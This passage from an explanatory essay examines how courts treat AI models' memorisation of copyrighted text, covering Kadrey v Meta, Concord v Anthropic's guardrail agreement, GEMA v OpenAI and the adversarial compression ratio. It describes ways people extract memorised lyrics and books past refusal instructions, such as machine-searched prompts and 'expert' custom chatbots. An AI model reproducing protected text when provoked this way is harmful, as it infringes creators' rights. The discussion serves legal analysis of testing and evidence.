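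Perfect refusal would have reduced the 50 words to none, but Meta won without it. Chhabria's main concern was that a model trained on novels could flood the market with competing books that copy none of their sentences, which no instruction against quoting can prevent. He ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of such harm.

An older case suggests how a refusal might help even if a court decides that the weights contain a copy. In 2015, a US appeals court held that Google could scan millions of library books and keep complete digital copies, partly because people who searched them saw only short snippets. The plaintiffs' researchers spent weeks trying to extract as much text as possible, and never got as much as 16% of any book.

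An AI company could make the same argument about memorised text behind a guardrail. Google's argument was stronger, however, because its system permanently blocked one page in ten whatever anyone searched for, while an instruction works only as well as the model follows it.

### An agreement to keep the guardrails

In *Concord v Anthropic*, the copyright owners accepted suppression as an interim measure. Eight music publishers, including Concord and Universal, sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023. They later asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. At a hearing in November 2024, the judge strongly recommended that the parties reach an agreement about outputs, and they filed one on 30 December.

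Anthropic agreed to maintain its existing guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to apply them to future models. These terms appear in *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows such lawsuits. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic has to investigate it. The agreement sets the existing guardrails' performance as the standard and doesn't require Anthropic to remove anything from the weights. The judge approved it on 2 January 2025, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

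The agreement resolved only part of the publishers' request. They also asked the court to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics to train new models, and it refused in March 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that this decision was only about training, because the agreement had already dealt with Claude's output. The court found the request too broad and the evidence of irreparable harm insufficient. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* concludes that claimants may find it easier to get guardrails at an early stage than a ban on training.

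A company can add a guardrail at little cost and remove it if it wins the case, but it can't so easily recover the time lost if it has to leave data out of a new model. So the fact that the publishers accepted guardrails while they waited for a trial is weak evidence that guardrails would satisfy them, or a court, as a final remedy.

In the same month, the court dismissed several of the publishers' other claims but allowed them to try again. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that they had failed to show that other users had infringed their rights, or that Anthropic knew about it. If refusal always worked, it would defeat such claims, since no user could get the lyrics. But if it sometimes failed, it might help the publishers, because a company that instructs its model not to recite a particular song presumably suspects that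 the model can, and the instruction could be evidence of what the company knew.

### Text that only unusual prompts produce

OpenAI told the Munich court that GEMA had provoked the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times, sometimes on custom chatbots described as experts who know every song lyric. The court accepted that a user who provokes an output may become responsible for it in place of the provider, but held that simple prompts like GEMA's don't shift responsibility to the user.

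By that standard, the machine-chosen tokens that got a famous quotation out of Llama-2 would be poor evidence in a claim against a provider over its outputs. A court might well hold the person who ran the search responsible for the copy. The same tokens could still be good evidence about what the weights contain, because who is responsible for a reply is a separate question from where its words came from. The Munich court didn't have to decide whether such a prompt would prove memorisation, because GEMA's ordinary questions had already produced the text.

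American courts may give this kind of evidence less weight. If they find a copy only where extraction is straightforward, as Lemley and Cooper expect, text extracted with a prompt that took hours of automated search to find will seldom qualify. OpenAI made a similar argument against the New York Times in 2024, alleging that the newspaper paid someone to "hack" its products with tens of thousands of attempts. The court let the newspaper's claim over similar outputs proceed in 2025, but at that stage it had to decide only whether the claim was plausible.

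Adversarial testing can also help the defendant. In *Kadrey* and the Google Books case, determined attempts to extract text recovered little, and the judges treated this as a reason to think that ordinary users would get even less. A company with a strong guardrail may therefore welcome this testing.

None of these courts relied on the adversarial compression ratio (ACR). GEMA hardly needed it, because its questions were very short compared with the lyrics. A question of a dozen tokens can carry about 200 bits. Specifying an unfamiliar lyric of 300 tokens would take around 1,000 bits, or perhaps half that if the chorus repeats, so the question couldn't have supplied the words.

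The ACR also fits copyright law rather badly. It counts only exact reproductions, but ChatGPT's versions of the nine lyrics infringed despite containing changes. It can also give a high score to a single sentence, which may be too short to matter. The quotation in the Llama-2 experiment had 16 words. Chhabria was untroubled by 50 words from a book, but the EU's highest court held in 2009 that even an 11-word extract can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation, so the same test result could be almost irrelevant in California but useful in Munich.

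A more practical problem with using the ACR against a system prompt is that the standard search needs access to the weights, and anyone with that access can run the model without the prompt and ask for the song. Asking directly is much easier to explain to a judge and produces the kind of evidence the Munich court accepted. The ACR would be more useful against a company that had trained the refusal into the weights, because there would be no instruction to delete.

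A claimant without the weights has fewer options. The Munich judgment mentions that users of OpenAI's programming interface can ask for the probabilities behind a reply, and that researchers can use them to judge whether the reply contains memorised text. But if the model refuses every time, the claimant gets only the probabilities behind the refusal. To learn more, the claimant would need a court order for access to the model without the instruction to refuse.
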